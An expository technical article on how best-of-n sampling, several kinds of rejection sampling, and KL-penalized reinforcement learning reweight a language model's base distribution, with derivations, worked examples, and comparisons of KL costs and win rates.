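# Best-of-n selection, rejection sampling and KL-regularized fine-tuning as reweighting a base distribution

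## Language models as distributions over continuations, and what reweighting means

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining, which produces the base model. The base model imitates its training text, including the faults, so developers use further methods to change what users get from it. Some methods leave the model unchanged and choose among its outputs. A filter discards responses that fail a check, and best-of-n selection draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Other methods train the model further. One way to compare these methods is to treat the base model as a probability distribution over whole responses and ask which responses each method makes more or less probable, and by how much.

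### From tokens to whole responses

A model writes one token at a time. It draws a token from its next-token distribution, adds it to the text, computes a fresh distribution for the following token, and goes on until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities along the way. For a prompt x and a response of three tokens,

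p(y₁y₂y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

The last factor in a response's probability is the probability of the end token, so a short response and a longer one that begins with the same words are separate outcomes with separate probabilities. *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation* (2026) handles responses of different lengths in the same way by letting the end token repeat with probability 1 after it first appears. The extra factors are all 1, so each response's probability stays the same.

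The possible continuations of a prompt form a tree. Each possible next token starts a branch, and each complete response is a path from the prompt to an end token. For this reason, *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) described models such as GPT-3 as "multiverse generators". *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) formalizes the tree and points out that most research examines only a small part of it, usually one highly probable path or a small set of samples. The rest of the tree includes refusals, gibberish and personas other than the helpful assistant.

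Suppose a tree has four responses, A, B, C and D, with base probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A and D begin with "The", and B and C begin with "In". The model then starts with "The" 55% of the time, and from there continues to A with probability 10/11 and to D with probability 1/11. It starts with "In" 45% of the time, and from there continues to B with probability 2/3 and to C with probability 1/3. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the four base probabilities.

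Selection and training both need a reward, a number attached to a whole response; here A, B, C and D have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on human judgements of which of two responses is better. A verifier is a simpler check that marks each response as passing (1) or failing (0), as the proof assistant Lean does with a formal proof. Supervised fine-tuning continues the first stage's next-token training on a smaller set of chosen responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring ones more probable. The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the prompt as the state, the response as the action, and the policy as the distribution over responses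 to a prompt. Any selection or training method produces a policy in this sense.

### Weights and their cost

The weight of a response is its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the base model. A weight of 5 means the response has become five times as probable, and a weight of 0 means the policy never produces it. The weights average exactly 1 over samples from the base model, so a method that raises the probability of some responses must lower the probability of others.

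A base model gives every string nonzero probability, so any policy can be written as a reweighting of it. Calling a method a reweighting is therefore informative only when a simple rule fixes the weights in advance, from the rewards and perhaps one or two settings, and when the weights stay small enough that the base model still accounts for most of the output.

The usual measure of size is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q,

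KL(p || q) = Σ p(y) ln( p(y) / q(y) )

The sum is over all responses, and KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. If p is the policy and q is the base model, the ratio inside the logarithm is the weight, so KL(policy || base) is the average log-weight over samples from the policy. It measures how far a method has moved the policy from the base model.

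### Filtering as conditioning

The simplest reweighting keeps only the responses with a reward of 2 or more. These are C and D, whose base probabilities sum to 0.2. Dividing each probability by 0.2 makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

| Response | Reward | Base probability | After filtering | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 5 |
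| D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 |

The average reward rises from 0.75 to 2.25. Every surviving response has a weight of 5, so the average log-weight, which is the KL divergence from the base model, is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. Sampling from the result means drawing from the base model until a response passes, which takes five draws on average. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that for any filter, the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the pass rate. The average number of draws is one over the pass rate, so the KL divergence is the logarithm of the average number of draws. If one response in a million passes, the KL divergence is 13.8 nats and sampling takes a million draws on average.

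Filtering conditions the base model on passing the check, which leaves the relative odds of passing responses unchanged. Kim and colleagues give the example of two sentences that both pass, one placing the first cultivation of potatoes in South America and the other in Africa. If the first is 100 times as probable as the second under the base model, it is still 100 times as probable after filtering, so the filter preserves whatever knowledge those odds encode.

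Many other policies also pass every time. For example, a policy that always returns D has a KL divergence of ln 20, or 3.00 nats, from the base model. Of this, ln 5 comes from always passing and ln 4 from never returning C, even though C also passes. Kim and colleagues prove that any always-passing policy's KL from the base model equals the filtered model's KL from the base model plus the policy's KL from the filtered model. The filtered model therefore has the lowest KL from the base model of any policy that always passes.

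Conditioning changes token probabilities from the start of the response, whereas a cruder procedure blocks a token only when it would make the response fail. In the example, the cruder sampler would start with "The" 55% of the time and then have to continue to D, and it would start with "In" 45% of the time and then have to continue to C. Every output passes, but D now has probability 0.55 and C has 0.45, even though the base model favours C by three to one. Conditioning preserves that ratio by cutting the probability of "The" from 0.55 to 0.25, because few responses that begin with it pass. Kim and colleagues describe the same effect for a ban on the word "malaria", where the filtered model has to make sentences about mosquitoes raising the risk of something less probable from the start.

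A standard language model would have to do that kind of anticipation at every token. Kim and colleagues prove that, for some base models and some quick checks, no efficient token-by-token model has exactly the filtered distribution, assuming the standard conjecture P ≠ NP. This conjecture implies that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast method for finding those solutions. Retrying until a response passes the check still samples exactly from the filtered distribution.

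### Why the direction of KL matters

KL is not symmetric, which matters in practice when a developer trains a model to approximate a target distribution. Forward KL, KL(target || model), averages over samples from the target, while reverse KL, KL(model || target), averages over samples from the model. For example, two models might imperfectly approximate the filtered distribution (0, 0, 0.75, 0.25). The first puts 0.05 on each of A and B but keeps the correct three-to-one odds between C and D, and the second always returns C.

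The leaky model is close to the target in forward KL, at 0.11 nats, while the model that always returns C is infinitely far away because it never produces D, which the target does. The ranking flips in reverse KL, where the C-only model is 0.29 nats away and the leaky model is infinitely far away because it sometimes produces responses that the target rules out. Every ordinary language model gives at least a little probability to responses that a filter rules out. Dymetman (2026) concludes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that reverse KL to a filtered model is therefore infinite for all of them, while forward KL remains usable.

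With softer targets, neither divergence has to be infinite, but the tendencies remain. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) calls forward KL mass-covering because it becomes large when the model gives too little probability to anything the target produces. The paper calls reverse KL mode-seeking because this divergence can stay small when the model concentrates on a few of the target's most likely outputs. These labels apply when the model cannot match its target, since a model that can match it minimizes both divergences, at zero, by doing so.

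The two directions of KL also correspond to different ways of training. Minimizing forward KL amounts to supervised fine-tuning on samples from the target, as *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes. This is because forward KL equals the model's next-token loss, summed over each response and averaged over the target's responses, minus the target's entropy, which training cannot change. Minimizing reverse KL requires fresh samples from the model during training, as in reinforcement learning.

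### Three meanings of "rejection sampling"

The term "rejection sampling" refers to at least three procedures in the literature. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, uses it for the filter above, which discards an unacceptable response and generates another. The output follows the filtered distribution, and the model's parameters don't change.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces classical rejection sampling to John von Neumann in 1951. The algorithm draws a candidate from a proposal distribution that is easy to sample, then accepts it with a probability proportional to the ratio of its target probability to its proposal probability. The retry filter is the special case in which every acceptance probability is 0 or 1.

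*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies rejection sampling to language models, with the tilted distribution as the target. This distribution is the base probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalized, and it maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model. A smaller β gives more weight to high-reward responses. The procedure draws a response from the base model and accepts it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r is its reward and r_max is the highest reward any response can have. If the response is rejected, the procedure draws again. The probability that a given draw is y and is accepted is base(y) × exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). Dividing by the overall acceptance rate cancels r_max and gives exactly the tilted distribution.

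The acceptance rate is the average of exp((r − r_max)/β) over base samples, and the expected number of draws per accepted sample is one over that rate. In the example with β = 1, the algorithm accepts A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.050, 0.135, 0.368 and 1. It accepts 17% of draws, so an accepted sample takes 5.9 draws on average. The accepted responses are A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.146, 0.238, 0.323 and 0.293, so this policy still returns A sometimes, unlike the filter.

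The number of draws needed at small β depends on what one knows about the rewards. At β = 0.5 the example needs 13 draws, and as β goes to 0 the number levels off at 20, because only D survives and D turns up once in 20 draws on average. *Q-Probe* (2024) gives an expected runtime equal to an upper bound on exp(reward/β), which grows without limit as β goes to 0. Strictly, the expected number of draws is that bound divided by the average of exp(reward/β) under the base model, which also grows. But the number of draws can still grow without limit when r_max is unknown. If a user sets the maximum at 4 when it is really 3, the number of draws rises by a factor of exp(1/β), to 16 at β = 1, 96 at β = 0.5 and about 440,000 at β = 0.1. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, likewise consider exact rejection sampling infeasible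 for strong reward pressure when only a loose bound is available. Even when the maximum is known exactly, the number of draws levels off at one over the best response's base probability, which may be astronomical for real responses hundreds of tokens long.

In their experiments, Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing 64 candidates and using the highest reward among them as r_max, which makes the method approximate. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step, which changes the distribution before any reweighting by reward.

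In industry, "rejection sampling" usually means scoring a batch of responses and keeping the best one or the best few, often for further training. Liu and colleagues cite work from Anthropic and Meta's Llama 2 report for this usage. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning samples responses, keeps those that pass or score best, and trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. The result is a new model that answers with a single draw and may generalize from its training examples in ways that a filter would not. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n selection with no training.

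### Two routes to one distribution?

The retry filter and the classical algorithm reweight by taking extra draws for every response, while training does the reweighting once, in advance. In theory, both approaches can target the same distribution. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, analyse a soft version of best-of-n, which picks one of n draws at random with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). As n grows, its output distribution approaches the tilted distribution, which is also the unconstrained optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning. They also show that supervised training on base samples, each weighted in proportion to exp(reward/β), targets the same distribution.

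Those results assume an accurate reward and, for selection, unlimited draws. For training, they identify only the target distribution, which a network may be unable to represent or may fail to learn from the responses it sees. Determining whether selection and training produce the same distribution in practice therefore requires both derivation and experiment.

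## Best-of-n sampling: the exact output distribution and its KL cost

Best-of-n sampling uses rewards only to rank its n draws, so doubling every reward, or replacing each reward with its rank, would not change which one it selects. The output distribution therefore depends only on n and on how each response ranks among the base model's samples. This lets us write the distribution exactly and calculate its KL divergence from the base model.

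### The output distribution

Take a response y, and suppose that no other response has the same reward. Let F be the probability that a base sample scores no higher than y, and let F⁻ be the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference between the two is y's base probability. All n draws score no higher than y with probability Fⁿ, and all n score strictly lower with probability (F⁻)ⁿ. Best-of-n returns y when no draw beats it and at least one draw is y, so

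best-of-n(y) = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove this result and build most of their analysis on it. For the four-response example with n = 4, it gives:

| Response | Reward | Base probability | F⁻ | F | Best-of-4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.13 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.3471 | 1.16 |
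| C | 2 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.4049 | 2.70 |
| D | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.1855 | 3.71 |

Best-of-4 raises the mean reward from 0.75 to 1.71, with a KL divergence of 0.566 nats from the base model. The filter that kept only C and D reached a mean reward of 2.25, with a KL divergence of 1.61 nats. Best-of-4 still returns A when all four draws are A, which happens one time in 16.

Real responses are usually long, and each has a tiny probability, so F and F⁻ almost coincide. Call their common value u, the rank of the response: the share of base samples that it beats. The weight, (Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ) / (F − F⁻), then approaches the slope of uⁿ, which is

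weight = n·uⁿ⁻¹

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) states this weight as a ratio of densities for continuous distributions. With n = 64, the weight is 64 for the best response, 34 at the 99th percentile, 0.08 at the 90th percentile and about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ at the median. The weight passes 1 at u = 0.936, so best-of-64 makes the top 6.4% of base samples more probable and the rest less probable.

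The same reasoning gives the mean reward of best-of-n. The winner's rank is the highest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. If Q(u) is the reward at rank u, the mean reward is the integral of Q(u) × n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, as *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) shows. For large n, nearly all of the integral comes from the upper end of the base model's reward distribution.

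### The KL formula

In the continuous case the log-weight is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u over best-of-n's outputs is −1/n, so averaging the log-weight gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

In 2022 Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao explained the formula in OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*. Best-of-n is roughly like keeping only the top 1/n of samples, which would give a KL divergence of ln n. The exact divergence for best-of-n is lower, by almost one nat when n is large, because best-of-n spreads its output over a range of ranks instead of cutting off sharply.

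Hilton and Gao stated the formula on the condition that the distribution has no point masses, meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. A language model's distribution consists entirely of point masses, but researchers kept using the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues list six works from 2020 to 2024 that did so, including *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a similar history.

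### Why the formula is only an upper bound

Beirami and colleagues give a counterexample to the equality in which a model produces 0 or 1 with equal probability and 1 has the higher reward. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the probability of returning 1 approaches 1, twice its base probability, so the KL divergence approaches ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and never exceeds it. The formula, however, grows without bound, and at n = 16 it gives 1.84 nats when the true figure is 0.693.

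The formula fails here because many ranks belong to the same response. If all base samples are lined up by reward, the copies of response y fill the stretch from F⁻ to F. The formula gives these copies a weight that rises with rank u, n·uⁿ⁻¹, but a response can have only one weight, which is the average over its stretch. KL is the average of z ln z over base samples, where z is the weight. Because z ln z is convex, replacing varying weights with their average can lower the KL but never raise it. Summing over all responses, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is an upper bound on the KL for every n and every prompt.

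In the four-response example with n = 4, the formula gives a KL divergence of 0.636 nats, while the true value is 0.566. A accounts for 0.040 of the 0.070 difference and B for 0.026, because they have the largest base probabilities. D, which has a base probability of 0.05, accounts for less than 0.001.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the bound differently. The proof starts with n draws from an exponential distribution and applies an increasing function that turns each into a reward with the base model's reward distribution. Because the function preserves order, the largest draw becomes the largest reward. The KL divergence between the largest of n exponentials and a single exponential is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. By the data processing inequality, processing two random quantities in the same way cannot increase the KL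 divergence between them, so ln n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base model, first for their rewards and then for their responses. Equality holds when the processing loses no information, for instance when every response has its own reward and the rewards vary continuously.

Researchers often compare methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL. Beirami and colleagues point out that where researchers used the formula for best-of-n, the true curve is at least as good as the published one. An error in this direction can therefore only understate best-of-n's performance in published results.

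### When the formula is nearly exact

If no response has a base probability above δ, the formula overstates the KL by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is much less than 1. Beirami and colleagues derive this bound from a slightly sharper one, in which the sum of the squared base probabilities replaces δ. That sum is the probability that two independent draws are identical, so the error is at most four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n draws. For example, if n = 100 and no response has a base probability above one in a million, the formula gives 3.62 nats and the error is below 0.02 nats.

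The condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. Beirami and colleagues computed the exact KL for models with L equally likely responses, for L from 10 to 10,000. The formula stayed close to the exact value as long as n was well below L, and the exact KL levelled off around n = L. In general, the exact KL levels off at ln(1/ε), where ε is the base probability of the best response, because best-of-n eventually returns that response almost every time. Once the KL levels off, the formula's error grows without limit as n increases.

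Short factual prompts can reach this regime at small n. Beirami and colleagues tested a 9-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model, using each response's log-probability as its reward. For prompts with few likely answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at n of about 20.

Ties in the reward cause the same problem even when every individual response is rare. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, all responses with the same reward share one weight, and the interval from F⁻ to F covers the whole group. A pass-or-fail verifier produces only two groups. If 20% of base responses pass, the KL cannot exceed ln 5, or 1.61 nats, however long and varied the responses are. That limit is the KL when the selected response always passes. At n = 16 the KL is 1.44 nats, while the formula gives 1.84. The coin is the special case with a pass rate of one half. Mroueh's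 proof covers ties, so the formula is still an upper bound, but it may be a poor estimate on tasks with pass-or-fail scoring.

Beirami and colleagues also propose an estimator that needs only the base probability ε of the response that best-of-n returned:

estimate = (1 − ε)ⁿ × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ] × ln([1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ]/ε)

The estimator treats the returned response as a single block of size ε at the top of the ranking and everything below it as continuous. When nε is small it reduces to the original formula, and when nε is large it approaches ln(1/ε). Averaged over best-of-n's outputs in the four-response example, it gives the following results, in nats:

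| n | True KL | Average estimate | ln n − (n − 1)/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 2.79 | 2.81 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.91 |

Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average estimate is never below the true KL. They give no proof, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases. They prove that each estimate lies between zero and the value of the original formula, which limits how much the estimates can vary.

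The variation can still be large when the best response is very rare. In one of their examples, the model has five possible responses. The best has probability 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. As n grows, the KL levels off near ln 4, or 1.39 nats, until n approaches 10,000. Then best-of-n starts to find the rare response, and the KL climbs towards 9.21 nats. During this climb, a single estimate depends heavily on whether the samples include the rare response.

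### What a nat costs and what it buys

A common measure of improvement is the win rate, which is how often a response from the policy scores higher than a fresh response from the base model, with ties counting as half a win. For best-of-n, the win rate is at most n/(n + 1). The comparison uses n + 1 independent draws from the base model, n for best-of-n and one for its opponent. Without ties, each draw is equally likely to be the best, so the opponent wins with probability 1/(n + 1). Ties can only help the opponent. If its response ties with k ≥ 1 of the others for the top score, breaking the tie at random would give it the win with probability 1/(k + 1), but the win rate gives it half a win, which is at least as much.

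Ties also lower the limit that the win rate approaches as n grows, from 1 to 1 − ε/2, which is 0.75 for the coin. In the four-response example, best-of-4 wins 77.6% of the time, below the bound of 80%.

For large n the KL formula is close to ln n − 1, so each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about e, or 2.7:

| KL formula (nats) | n, to the nearest whole number | Highest possible win rate |
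|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 86% |
| 2 | 19 | 95% |
| 3 | 54 | 98.2% |
| 4 | 147 | 99.3% |
| 5 | 402 | 99.8% |
| 6 | 1,096 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 59,873 | 99.998% |

Hilton and Gao considered this growth the method's main limitation. In the settings they had studied, such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Matching that distance with best-of-n would take around 60,000 samples per response.

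A filter that retries until it draws a response in the top fraction w of base samples needs 1/w draws on average, and Beirami and colleagues show that its win rate is 1 − w/2. In the continuous case, best-of-4 wins 80% of the time at a KL of 0.64 nats. A filter with the same KL accepts the top 53% and wins only 74% of the time. A filter that uses four draws on average accepts the top 25% and wins 88% of the time, but its KL is 1.39 nats. Best-of-n therefore wins more often at the same KL, while the filter wins more often with the same average number of draws. Which of these matters depends on whether the developer worries more about changing the model's behaviour or about the computing bill. Best-of-n is hard to beat at a given KL because it is essentially the policy that KL-penalized reinforcement learning would reach with a suitably transformed reward, as Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024)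 show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*.

Mroueh shows that if rewards under the base model have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the mean reward by more than σ√(2·KL). At the KL of best-of-4 this limit is 1.13σ, and for normally distributed rewards best-of-4 gains 1.03σ. At n = 64 the limit is 2.52σ and the gain is about 2.3σ. Best-of-n comes close to the limit in both cases, but doubling the limit takes four times the KL.

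The KL of best-of-n grows only logarithmically with n, but selecting more often within each response can raise it further. Blockwise best-of-n draws n candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the best, and repeats. This requires a reward that can score unfinished responses. Beirami and colleagues prove that its KL is at most the best-of-n formula multiplied by the expected number of blocks. With n = 4 and 20 blocks, the bound is 12.7 nats. Selecting among whole responses would require n of about 900,000 to reach that KL, while the blockwise method still takes roughly the computation of four full responses.

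### No weight exceeds n

To return y, best-of-n must draw y at least once. The probability of drawing y in n attempts is at most n times its base probability, so its weight is at most n. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove the same cap from the exact distribution, by writing the weight as a sum of n terms that each lie between 0 and 1:

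weight = Fⁿ⁻¹ + Fⁿ⁻²F⁻ + … + (F⁻)ⁿ⁻¹

The cap also applies to whole categories of response. If the base model produces some kind of response once in a million samples, best-of-100 produces it at most once in 10,000, whatever the reward function.

The argument from drawing y uses only the fact that the output is one of the n draws, so it holds for any rule for choosing among them. An average log-weight cannot exceed the largest log-weight, so all such rules have a KL of at most ln n. Gentler rules have lower limits. For the soft version of best-of-n, which picks a draw with probability proportional to exp(reward/β), Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove a bound of

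ln( n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−R/β)) )

where rewards lie between 0 and R. The bound falls to zero as β grows and the choice becomes random. As β shrinks it rises to ln n, which is looser than the standard formula by (n − 1)/n. *ExpBoN* (2026) analyses a variant that adds random noise to the rewards before choosing, and its KL bound is the smaller of ln n and a term that shrinks as the noise grows.

Schweisthal and colleagues use the exact weights to estimate from logged data how well best-of-n would have done. Suppose a company uses a language model through an interface that returns text but no probabilities, and has a log of prompts, each with one response and a record of how well that response worked. A standard method multiplies each logged outcome by the weight of its response, but computing that weight ordinarily requires the response's probability under both policies. For best-of-n the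 weight depends only on F and F⁻, so the company can estimate it by drawing fresh responses to the same prompt and counting how many score lower than the logged one. The full estimator starts from a model's predictions of the outcomes and corrects them using the weighted outcomes.

The researchers tested the estimator on GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset, with three small language models and two reward models. They stored 512 responses per question but revealed whether the answer was correct for only one of them. The estimates closely matched the accuracy computed from all the stored responses. At n = 256, weighting without the predictions gave confidence intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide.

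Larger n still makes such estimates less precise. In a simulation with 4,096 logged responses and rewards of 0 or 1, the 95% confidence interval had a width of 0.052 at n = 8 and 0.455 at n = 256, which is too wide to be of much use. Mroueh's exponential argument helps explain this because it applies to many measures of distance besides KL, including the chi-squared divergence, which equals the variance of the weights over base samples. For best-of-n, this variance is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. It can be as high as 3.3 at n = 8 and 127 at n = 256, where a few logged responses have most of the total weight.

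Mroueh also bounds other measures of the change from the base distribution. Total variation, the share of probability moved from some responses to others, is at most 0.92 for best-of-64. KL(base || policy) is at most n − 1 − ln n. For best-of-64 this bound is 58.8 nats, compared with 3.17 for KL(policy || base), because KL(base || policy) weights responses by their base probability, including those that best-of-n has almost eliminated.

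### What the KL figure leaves out

In the continuous case, the KL formula depends only on n. If the reward were an arbitrary number computed from the text of each response, unrelated to its meaning, best-of-64 would still be 3.17 nats from the base model, but its responses would be no more helpful, honest or concise on average. Reversing a good reward, so that the method returned the worst of 64 responses, would also give 3.17 nats. The win rate has a similar limitation, since the bound of n/(n + 1) counts wins under the same reward used for selection.

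Beirami and colleagues treat a small KL as a sign that a policy has largely kept the base model's capabilities. This is reasonable for behaviour that appears in most responses, because removing it would produce a large KL. A small KL is much weaker evidence that less common behaviour has been kept. If 10% of the base model's responses admit uncertainty, a filter that removed all of them would produce a KL of only 0.11 nats.

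The figure is also unreliable for comparing different methods. Hilton and Gao warn that "not all nats are equal", having found best-of-n more efficient per nat than reinforcement learning at small KL divergences. Two policies with the same KL divergence from the base model may therefore differ in how much reward they gained and which behaviours they changed.

Published KL figures are usually averages over many prompts, so they don't show which prompts changed most. Suppose half the prompts in a test have one near-certain answer and the other half are open-ended. Best-of-64 would leave the output distribution almost unchanged on the first half and move it by about 3.17 nats on the second, for an average of 1.59. A method that moved the distribution by 1.59 nats on every prompt would have the same average.

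## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as Bayesian updating

Policies with the same KL divergence from the base model can earn quite different rewards. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty searches for the policy that earns the most reward at a given KL, and this target has an exact formula, the tilted distribution. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argued in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this formula is best understood as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

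Without the penalty, training would aim only for the highest average reward, and the best policy would always return the top-scoring response. In the four-response example it would return D every time. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. A perfect reward or perfect exploration would not prevent it, because any probability left on a lower-scoring response reduces the average. The penalized objective for a policy q is

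J(q) = (mean reward under q) − β × KL(q || base)

### Why the tilted distribution is optimal

Let Z be the average of exp(r/β) over samples from the base model. The tilted distribution is then

tilted(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward in terms of the tilted distribution:

r(y) = β ln( tilted(y) / base(y) ) + β ln Z

Now put this expression into J in place of the reward. The KL penalty contributes −β ln( q(y) / base(y) ) for each response, the two base probabilities cancel, and what remains is

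J(q) = β [ ln Z − KL(q || tilted) ]

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is a KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when q is the tilted distribution. The tilted distribution is therefore the only optimum, and its J is β ln Z.

In the four-response example with β = 1, Z is 3.428 and the tilted distribution is the one that classical rejection sampling produced (0.146, 0.238, 0.323, 0.293). The identity also measures how far any other policy falls short of it:

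| Policy | Mean reward | KL from base | J at β = 1 | KL(policy \|\| tilted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.482 |
| Best-of-4 | 1.713 | 0.566 | 1.147 | 0.085 |
| Filter keeping C and D | 2.250 | 1.609 | 0.641 | 0.591 |
| Always D | 3.000 | 2.996 | 0.004 | 1.228 |
| Tilted distribution | 1.763 | 0.531 | 1.232 | 0 |

In every row, the last two columns add up to 1.232.

Korbak and colleagues include the penalty in the reward, which gives another way to see the result. Each response then has an adjusted reward of r − β ln(q/base), which falls as the policy makes the response more probable. If one response had a higher adjusted reward than another, shifting a little probability from the lower one to the higher one would raise J. At the optimum no such shift can raise J, so all four responses have the same adjusted reward, 1.232. Korbak and colleagues point out that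 this reward is unusual for reinforcement learning because it depends on the policy being trained to maximize it.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true, and renormalizes to get the posterior. The tilted distribution has the same form, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. For example, suppose A is ten times as likely as D under the base model, but D's reward is higher by 3. With β = 1, this difference multiplies the odds of D over A by e³, or about 20, so D is about twice as likely as A under the tilted distribution.

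A likelihood cannot exceed 1, so Korbak and colleagues assume that all rewards are negative. Any bounded reward can be shifted to meet this condition, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. If the constant is the maximum reward, each sample's likelihood is the probability that classical rejection sampling accepts it. The "evidence" can then be the event that a draw is accepted, and the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on that event.

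How literally to take the Bayesian interpretation depends on the reward. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the likelihood is that probability, and the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. The interpretation is also literal for a pass-or-fail filter, where the likelihood is 1 or 0. But when the reward is a score on an arbitrary scale, the observed event is only a mathematical device, and the choice of β determines how strong the supposed evidence is. Halving β squares every likelihood, which is equivalent to updating on the same evidence twice.

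When statisticians cannot compute a posterior directly, they can use variational inference, which chooses a family of manageable distributions and finds the member q with the lowest KL(q || posterior). By the identity above, KL-penalized training does the same, where the family contains every distribution that the network can represent. J/β is the evidence lower bound. It never exceeds ln Z, the log of the average likelihood, and the gap between them is KL(q || tilted).

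The idea is older than language models. Korbak and colleagues derive it from control as inference, a framework that treats choosing good actions as inferring which actions an optimal agent would have taken. In *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), Hwang, Suri and colleagues trace that framework to work by Dayan and Hinton in 1997. Many later papers rely on a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine. Jaques and colleagues fine-tuned sequence models with the KL-penalized objective in 2017.

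For Korbak and colleagues, the main benefit of the Bayesian view is that it separates the choice of a target distribution from the choice of how to approximate it. A project can fail at either, because the target may not express what people want or training may not reach the target. The view also treats training and sampling as two ways to approximate a posterior, since statisticians also do this by drawing samples.

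Hwang and colleagues use this second route for agents built on commercial models whose parameters they cannot change. Their algorithm runs several attempts at a task in parallel. At chosen steps, it drops some attempts and duplicates others, favouring those with more future reward as predicted by a separately trained model. If the predictions were exact, the distribution of the weighted attempts would approach the tilted distribution as the number of attempts grew. In simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting. With enough parallel attempts, it also beat training with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that needs access to the parameters. The practical version is only loosely Bayesian, because the predictor learns the average future reward instead of the average of its exponential, as the theory requires,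 and because a user who wants one answer can keep the best attempt.

Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximization without a KL term degrades the model, whereas generative distributional control, which is not reinforcement learning, achieves comparable results by minimizing forward KL to a target. This is good evidence that matching a target distribution is enough. But the reinforcement learning description of the penalized objective is still correct, because the identity shows that the two descriptions are the same function of the policy.

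### KL budgets and reward floors

Instead of setting β, a developer might set a KL budget and maximize mean reward within it, or set a minimum mean reward and minimize the KL needed to achieve it. Tilted distributions solve both problems.

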